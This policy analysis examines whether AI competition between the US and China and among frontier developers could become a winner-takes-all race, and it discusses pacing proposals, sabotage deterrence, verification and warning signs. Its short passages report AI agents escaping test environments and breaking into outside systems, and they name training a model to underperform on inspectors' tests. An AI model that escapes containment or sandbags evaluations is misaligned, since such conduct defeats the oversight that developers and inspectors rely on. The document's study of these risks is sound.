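| Capability | Who competes | The prize | How long a lead might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Intelligence agencies, criminals and the developers whose models they use | Access to rivals' networks, and protection for one's own | Weeks or months |
| Advanced chips and power | Chipmakers, data-centre owners and the US and Chinese governments | The ability to train and run more AI | Years |
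| Military autonomy | Armed forces and weapons makers | Weapons that work without a human operator | Months for software, years for production |
| Robotics | Manufacturers, especially in China | Cheaper production and more exports | Years |

Furman says second best may not be good enough in cyber operations, because success depends on how a system compares with the rival's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found that AI can carry out longer and longer cyber tasks on its own, and that recent progress has been faster than the earlier trend.

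The first mover in cyber rarely keeps its lead for long. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed publishing its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of its cyber abilities. According to Minval, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times after its release, and within days one of them had posted a version without its safeguards. But an attacker can do lasting damage with a short lead, for example by hiding in a network before the defender repairs it. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, thinks AI could also give defenders a major advantage by fixing badly written code (*Brookings' Are the US and China really in an AI “race”? (2026)*).

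A lead in chips lasts longer because rivals can't copy a factory by downloading it. In the same discussion, Kyle Chan doubts that a single Huawei chip will ever match Nvidia's best, though Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together. China has its own means of pressure. Froman notes in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that in October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

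Electricity is a weaker point for the United States. China generated more than twice as much as the United States did in 2023, according to CSIS, and Edelman says American developers face very long waits to connect new power plants to the grid. Voters have become another obstacle. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sharp drop in AI shares after Americans backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections.

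Military autonomy is harder to judge because armed forces keep much of it secret. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, and each side studies the other's captured equipment. Clever software therefore gives less of an advantage than the ability to build many drones and train people to use them. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is still far less than technology companies spend. Edelman worries most about an accident in which an unreliable system shoots something down, nobody can explain why, and leaders have little time to de-escalate.

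China is far ahead in installing robots. Its factories added 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and it made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots, according to Minval. Froman puts American installations in 2024 at about 34,000. Chan says China benefits from having both the parts suppliers and the factories that use the robots, which provide data for training the next generation. This feedback loop is much slower than one that runs on software, because each cycle involves building and installing machines. A country that comes second can still buy robots, though it may become dependent on the seller.

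### Is AGI the wrong finish line?

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspects that the United States is racing towards the wrong goal. He doubts that anyone will know exactly when AI becomes AGI. He also asks what a country with a six-month lead could do that would put it in a "categorically different situation". China is putting simpler AI into its factories, and Froman thinks that might transform an economy more than a better chatbot would.

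The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through industry first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese developers to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, and notes that the United States also lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

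However, China may not be winning the contest Froman has in mind. CSIS finds that surveys of AI adoption contradict one another. In one from Microsoft, 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese.

The larger weakness is that Froman treats a six-month lead as six months of ordinary progress, when a tenfold speed-up in research would produce five years of progress in that time. His argument is strong if the feedback in AI research stays weak, or if the gains take years to reach factories and armies. If neither is true, a six-month lead might be decisive. Even if Froman is right about the finish line, governments that disagree with him can still race.

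### What favours each outcome

Incremental competition is most likely if returns to research effort (*r*) stay below 1. A leader's advantage then stops growing, and rivals can catch up by copying. Developers would also have to realise this, which could take years because each knows little about the others' research.

Fast diffusion helps in a similar way. When new methods reach every developer within months, an early discovery is worth less, and customers gain more by using AI well than by waiting for the best model. But governments may respond to rapid copying with secrecy, which would slow diffusion.

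Weak profits at the frontier might leave developers without the money for ever larger models, so that the survivors settle into selling cheap ones. They might also persuade a company with huge computing bills that only a breakthrough can save it. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That expectation doesn't satisfy the belief condition, because losing customers to a rival is different from losing everything. It does show that ordinary competition can push a company to automate its research.

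Physical bottlenecks tend to produce limited races. If chips or electricity are scarce, companies and governments compete for those first, and the shortage slows any software explosion that depends on large experiments. Limited races are also likely where an advantage over a rival matters more than absolute quality, as in cyber operations and war.

### How a cyber race could become the single race

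A limited race can turn into a single race because the same general models and chips serve both. It could happen like this:

1. The United States and China each fear that the other's AI will find flaws in their networks first, so they restrict access to the best models. The United States has already taken such a step. According to Minval, sudden American export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two of its models in June 2026.
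2. Each new lead disappears within months. Officials decide that the speed of improvement matters more than any one model, and pay for AI that can design better hacking models. This is still a limited race.
3. The automated researchers turn out to be good at improving models of every kind. Both governments give them more chips and make the work secret.
4. Each side now has to guess how fast the other is moving. An intelligence report concludes that the rival's research has sped up sharply, and it may be as wrong as the American forecasts of Soviet missiles were.
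5. A leak or a major cyberattack makes the programmes public. Leaders on both sides declare that coming second would be a permanent defeat, and they take chips and money away from other uses of AI to avoid it.

At the fifth step, the contest meets the conditions for priority, belief and recognition. The fourth step is the most dangerous because it can happen even if neither programme is close to success. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warns that expectations about AGI leave a lot of room for such misunderstandings. He and Karl Mueller want the United States to focus on preventing conflict and building resilience during the transition to AGI.

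The path could also end early. If the automated researchers in the second step produce little, officials will have no reason to give them more chips. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, the fear behind the first step will fade. China might also stay out. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that China's choice will depend partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. The first three steps would probably take years, but the last two could take only weeks if the chips and automated researchers were already in place.

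## Could restraint or agreement prevent the race?

Restraint could prevent a winner-takes-all race, but nothing companies or governments had agreed to by early December 2026 would stop a competitor determined to race. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed some of their work by weeks and want rules that bind everyone. The United States and China are discussing AI accidents and military use, but neither has accepted a limit on automated AI research.

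### What the companies have given up

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

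Anthropic's chief executive turned the idea into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outside experts the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
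3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but he does not want training to stop. He thinks the second step needs government support because some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. For example, competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

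Both companies have also slowed down on their own, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it later called "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and put off pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says no incident prompted this delay.

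| Step | Known cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI gives no figure | No rival announced a matching pause at the time |
| OpenAI's shelved release | Revenue from an October launch | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November |
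| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | OpenAI called for shared limits on the day Amodei announced it, but no new delay |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Staff time and the risk of exposing secrets | OpenAI promised to do the same |

The report of Google's releases comes from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site (*Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Rivals have mostly copied only the easiest step, giving evaluators access. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back releases (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A company that only holds back releases is still in the race and has more chips free for research.

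Outsiders can't confirm most of these sacrifices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company gave up more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thinks this lost it much of a lead of several months.

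OpenAI's sacrifices are equally hard to judge. It paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

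### Two weeks or three months

Anthropic's most relevant promise is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait under Anthropic's rule absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then total 12 weeks under Anthropic's rule and about 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law.

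The real delay is even shorter than these totals, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would have done in seven, so a 14-day wait delays research by only a week.

A legal minimum would matter more if the research loop became very fast, since it would limit how short each trip around the loop (Ord's "generation time") could become. In the earlier example, where each trip makes AI 20% better, replacing monthly trips with 60-day ones would cut the gain over a year from almost ninefold to about threefold. The limit would not apply to improvements made without a new frontier model, such as better software around an existing one.

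No company is likely to adopt the longer wait alone. The leading developer has typically held first place for about seven weeks. If it waited 60 days while its closest rival didn't wait at all, the rival could start using an equally good model for research about 11 days before the leader did. A 14-day wait is shorter than the typical lead, which may be why Anthropic chose it.

### What governments have done

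On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits how fast a company may automate its research. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

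State law goes a little further on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues for a national law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. He wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules.

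An audit's usefulness depends on the standard it applies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that any reporting rule could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it actually works from. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker worries instead that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from new competitors.

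CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both want moderate safety rules. A law requiring audits has a reasonable chance, because Trump says he wants moderate rules and the companies have already accepted auditors in principle. A mandatory wait before using new models for research looks unlikely before 2029, unless a serious accident changes Trump's mind.

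Congress might well act against China first. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. An analyst quoted by CNA expects Beijing to find one of them, the MATCH Act, unacceptable. The act could widen America's lead but make an agreement harder to reach.

The US government has already shown that it can restrict AI companies. In mid-2026, its export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models, and around the same time it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reported. Both actions limited who could use a model but didn't stop the companies from using their models to build better ones.

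### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The channel doesn't limit what either side builds, but it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would remove one possible trigger for a race.

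The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said the countries should cooperate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His statement could cover research as well as weapons, but it only said what the two countries should do.

In the American account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

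The accounts are compatible, but together they show little more than a shared wish for human control. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to in Washington.

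### Threatening sabotage

If rivals cannot agree to hold back, the threat of sabotage might still deter them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Every state would expect the same response to its own bid, so none would gain by making one.

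The threat would escalate in stages, beginning with a state spying on its rival's AI projects. The state might then secretly corrupt a training run or damage the chips, later launch open cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that great powers are already in this position. They recommend stating clearly which actions would provoke which response, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

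The plan depends on detecting a bid in time. This would be hard, as it would be with a secret programme, especially if the decisive improvement were an algorithm. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies recognise 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years they would detect 40 bids and raise 95 false alarms, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. A government that waited three months for better evidence might be too late if its rival's research had already sped up tenfold.

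Sabotage could also start a war. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and its government would be under strong pressure to retaliate. A cyberattack is less provocative but might cause only a short delay, since the victim could restore its model from a copy. The victim could then scatter its chips and hide its work, making its next attempt at recursive AGI harder to detect.

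*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes how a lead could itself provoke an attack. It cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Deterrence might still discourage a government from announcing a crash programme, because an announcement would invite sabotage. It would do much less to stop two American companies from racing each other, since China would have to attack the United States to intervene. Fear of sabotage would also encourage states to race in secret. The race would then not meet the recognition condition, but the secrecy would not make anyone safer.

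### What inspectors would have to measure

A less violent solution is an agreement that each side can check. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch their factory gates. Missiles are large and easy to count, but inspectors checking a limit on recursive self-improvement would have to measure several less visible things.

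| What to measure | How inspectors could do it | How a cheat could evade them |
|---|---|---|
| The number and location of advanced chips | Factory records, site visits and electricity use | Smuggle chips or underreport production |
| What the chips are doing | Computing logs and monitoring devices | Disguise research as work for customers |
| The ability of the best internal model | Tests by embedded evaluators | Hide a model, or train it to do badly on the tests |
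| How much research AI does | Staff interviews and records of AI use | Label capability research as safety research |
| The efficiency of the software | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Keep the best methods secret |

Chips are the easiest input to AI development to monitor, because only a few factories can make advanced ones and running many of them takes a lot of power. But as software improves, the number of chips becomes a less reliable guide to AI capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same chips can do nine times as much after two years. To keep AI capability level, an agreement would have to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds every year, and negotiators would have to agree on how fast software was improving.

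OpenAI's proposed measure shows how hard that would be. It wants to base capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next words. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that OpenAI has not proposed any way to enforce its limits.

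Embedded evaluators could see much of what chip inspectors can't. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This would be a much bigger problem between states, because a Chinese inspector who understood an American laboratory's methods well enough to certify them could also report them to Beijing. The American government would hesitate to allow such inspections even if it had nothing to hide.

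The think tank RAND wants the United States to develop verification technology before deciding whether to seek such an agreement. This is part of its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). RAND argues that nobody knows which policy is best, so the country should invest now in keeping its options open. Those options include dominating AI development, building superintelligence jointly with China, and seeking a verifiable worldwide halt. The choice depends partly on how close the danger is, whether rivals can restrain themselves, and whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage.

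Investing in verification makes sense under almost any of these policies. Keeping every option open has a weakness, because Beijing would see preparations for both dominance and cooperation and might base its plans on the preparations for dominance. Clark, whose company favours pacing, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, another of RAND's options, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

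### How large a lead is large enough?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow further, he says, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them and could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to use export controls and measures against distillation to make the lead as large as possible and create what he calls "breathing room".

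In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were instead neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A large lead would leave room for caution, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

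Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would make the United States feel secure enough to slow down AI development. In a December 2026 article for ChinaTalk, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead the country would need first, and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, yet people keep finding other reasons to worry, such as China's engineers, electricity or data. Qian argues that these advantages would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, China can't turn its abundant electricity into computing power without advanced chips.

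Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants one to two extra years for safety. On these figures, today's lead is too short. A lead of one to two years would just about cover the extra time, but the United States would use up its whole advantage. To stay a year ahead as well, it would need a lead of two to three years.

The target therefore moves as Qian predicts. The missile gap also supports Qian's prediction, since the American build-up outlasted the fear that started it. But some of the worries could become justified before 2041. If China solves its chip problem in the 2030s, its plentiful electricity will matter a great deal.

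Trying to increase the lead may also undermine pacing, because one way to get further ahead is to automate research faster, which pacing is supposed to prevent. Beijing could also see the policy as containment, and China has little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

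### Does restraint stop a race or reveal one?

Public pauses are evidence that companies feel they are in a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the dilemma in July, and OpenAI has since complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Such statements suggest that the recognition condition is closer to being met. The pauses count against the belief condition, though, because a company convinced that a lead of a few weeks would decide everything would be reluctant to give up six weeks. A company with that belief could still pause if its fear of losing control of AI were stronger.

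A delay of a year or two would have little effect on whether a race begins by 2041, and could make a recognised race more likely. Slower progress would give governments time to understand the contest and negotiate, but also to start their own programmes.

To prevent the race, restraint would have to last. If an agreement took effect at the start of 2028 and had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 49% chance of surviving until the end of 2041. A collapse would not necessarily start a race. But if the governments publicly accused each other of cheating, each would have trained inspectors' estimates of the other's strength and little reason to trust a second agreement.

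## Which signs would tell the outcomes apart?

The best signs of a winner-takes-all race are costly choices that would make little sense in ordinary competition, such as turning away customers to keep chips for automated research. Speeches, benchmark records and new data centres get more attention but are weaker evidence, because they would be almost as common without such a race.

### What makes a sign useful

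A sign is useful if it is much more probable under one outcome than under the others. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the sign if a single race is coming by the probability of seeing it otherwise. A sign with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's forecast.

Suppose a forecaster starts by giving a single race a 20% chance, a figure used only for illustration. Suppose also that a sign would appear in 60% of the futures that lead to a race and in 20% of the others, so its ratio is 3. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 lead to a race, and the sign appears in 12 of them. It also appears in 16 of the other 80. If the forecaster sees the sign, the chance of a race rises to 12 in 28, or 43%. If the sign doesn't appear, the chance falls to 8 in 72, or 11%.

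Odds make the calculation quicker. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, unrelated sign with the same ratio would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%.

A second sign adds much less if it has the same cause as the first. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and several forecasters then moved their dates for automated research earlier, mainly because of that estimate. Suppose forecasters would react this way to such a report in 90% of the futures that lead to a race and in 80% of the others. Their reaction is then only 1.125 times as likely in the futures that lead to a race, so it raises the chance of a race from 43% to 46%. An independent sign that was three times as likely in those futures would raise it to 69%.

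Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times before METR's estimate, in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks why people needed METR before they believed the companies. An outside check is useful because a company might exaggerate, but the two figures describe the same acceleration.

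The ratio also depends on what would happen instead of a single race. Suppose wartime-style security at AI laboratories has a 50% chance of appearing before a single race, 30% in a limited race, and 5% under incremental competition or restraint. If limited races make up 40% of the alternatives, the ratio is 3.3. If they make up 80%, it falls to 2, because governments in a limited race would also guard laboratories that worked on cyber weapons.

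### Fourteen signs

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements.

| Group | Sign and threshold | Outcome it favours | Where to look | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | *r*: estimates from frontier developers' own data are clearly above 1 | Single race | Research papers, audits | Central estimates of about 0.8 to 1.9, mostly too uncertain to rule out values below 1 |
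| Technical | Research speed-up: at least three times the 2024–25 pace at two developers for a year | Single race | Outside assessments | About twice at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Technical | Automation: AI designs, runs and interprets over half of experiments without people | Single race | Company reports, embedded evaluators | Share unpublished; AI did 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision in August |
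| Company | Compute: two developers turn away profitable business to run automated research | Single race | Accounts, audits, customer limits | Not shown; developers don't publish how they divide their chips |
| Company | Delayed releases: two developers use their best models for research for six months before selling them | Single race | Training and release dates | Not met; Anthropic had kept one model for about four months by November |
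| Company | Secrecy: two developers stop reporting on research automation and refuse outside assessors | Single race | Publications, assessors' statements | Not met, though Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence |
| Company | Short leads: rivals match each leading product within six months, at lower prices, for three years | Incremental competition | Model tests, price lists | Largely met so far |
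| State | AGI programme: a government spends 0.5% of its budget on AI that designs AI | Single race | Budgets, contracts | None public; the Genesis Mission is smaller and serves science |
| State | Control: a government sets a frontier developer's research priorities or takes over its chips | Single race | Laws, orders, contracts | None public |
| State | Wartime-style security: researchers need clearance to work and permission to publish | Single race or limited race | Job advertisements, missing publications | No general rule announced in the US; China unclear |
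| State | Sabotage: a government blames a rival state for damaging a frontier AI project | Single race | Official accusations, incident reports | No confirmed public case |
| State | Crash programme: a government puts urgent funding into one capability | Limited race | Budgets, factory output | Met by China's programme to make its own chips |
| Recognition | Matching statements: two rivals officially say the first to recursive AGI will gain a permanent lead | Single race | Strategies, leaders' statements | Not met; Trump's slogan is vague and China denies racing |
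| Recognition | Treaty language: rivals accept binding, verified limits on automated research | Restraint | Treaty texts, inspection rules | Not met; there are talks and an incident channel |

None of the signs of a single race has reached its threshold, though the technical signs have moved furthest. The lack of signs of state involvement is better evidence against a race between governments than against a race between companies, because companies could race without a national AGI programme.

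The signs also differ in strength. An *r* clearly above 1 might be only 1.5 times as likely before a single race as otherwise, because competitors could respond by agreeing to hold back. Observing it would raise a 20% forecast to 27%. A public AGI programme of the size in the table might be ten times as likely before a race as otherwise, and observing one would raise the same forecast to 71%.

Thresholds make signs easy to check, but recording only whether a threshold was crossed hides near misses, which can be almost as informative as a crossing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to the public version, AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR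 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

A single company's speed-up can also be misleading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The threshold therefore requires a speed-up at two developers.

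The most valuable technical measurement would be the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Developers could help by publishing how much compute their models need to reach a fixed score and how that amount changes over time.

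A delayed release can be a sign of a race, if the company is keeping competitors from copying the model, or of restraint, if the model is unsafe. It would help to know whether the company still uses the model for research that makes future models more capable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but by early December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197* (2026). That makes it unlikely that OpenAI shelved the earlier model under a lasting policy of keeping its best AI for research.

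### Signs that mislead

Speeches about a race are weak evidence of one, because executives and politicians have reasons to give them even when they expect ordinary competition. According to the blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Any company whose AI helps its engineers could truthfully say as much, even if it expects to share the market with several rivals.

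News headlines have a similar problem. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) both describe AI companies as racing to automate research. Such coverage shows that outsiders recognise a race, but the recognition condition requires them to recognise a winner-takes-all race. A speech would be better evidence if the speaker committed to something expensive, such as moving chips from customers to research.

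A company's claims to investors about self-improvement are weak evidence of a winner-takes-all race. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses Anthropic's claims alongside its plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in an incremental market would also want investors to expect rapid progress, to raise its share price. A claim in a share prospectus is more reliable than one in an interview, because the company is legally liable for it. But even a true claim about faster research doesn't show that the company expects its rivals to lose everything.

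New benchmark records are weak evidence of a race, because AI companies set them every few months, as they would in any competitive market. If a record in the next six months is 99% likely before a race and 97% likely otherwise, seeing one raises a 20% forecast of a race to just 20.3%. Impressive results in mathematics are weak evidence too. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts how Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture within five hours of each other in November. Companies in incremental competition also have good reason to publish such results, which attract customers and staff. A developer that thought second place was worthless might prefer to hide its best results, so a sudden silence could be more informative than another record.

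**Data-centre spending.** Companies need data centres to serve customers whether or not they are racing, and a government worried about depending on foreign chips would pay for them as part of a limited race. The spending helps tell the outcomes apart when a company or government keeps a finished data centre for automated research even though renting it to customers would earn more.

### What researchers want companies to disclose

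Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies, which would go to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover three things:

- Likelihood: how far compute, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks hold back progress, and what the returns to research effort are.
- Onset: how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
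- Oversight: who decides to give AI a larger role in research, which important decisions it influences, how people supervise it, and what goes wrong.

They say that to estimate the returns to research effort, governments need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They also suggest letting independent experts test systems before companies use them internally, or placing experts inside the companies. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors.

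*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Some are easy to collect, such as the number of researchers on each team or a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. Others take more work, such as using software to track how researchers spend their time, or recording how AI contributed each time a company launches a large training run.

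They warn that no single measure is enough. Automation could eventually reduce the number of researchers, but until then, people who can do the remaining tasks become more valuable, so a company might hire more of them. Compute's share of the research budget is also ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on compute, then raises the compute budget to $18 billion. Compute's share rises from 80% to 90%, but the company could be running more AI researchers or just training larger models. A breakdown of how it uses its chips would show which.

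Companies would be reluctant to publish some of these figures because they reveal strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. The sensitive figures include how companies divide their compute, how far AI influences important decisions, and how often AI systems try to undermine research. Confidential reports would help a government prepare, but would be less useful for helping the public or a rival state recognise a race.

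### What reporting laws leave out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main laws and proposals of 2025 treat AI that a company uses only internally.

| Rule | What it provides for internal use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, serious incident reports within 15 days, and protection for some whistleblowers | The underlying test data and any independent check |
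| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The test data, any independent check, and whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model before it goes on the market |
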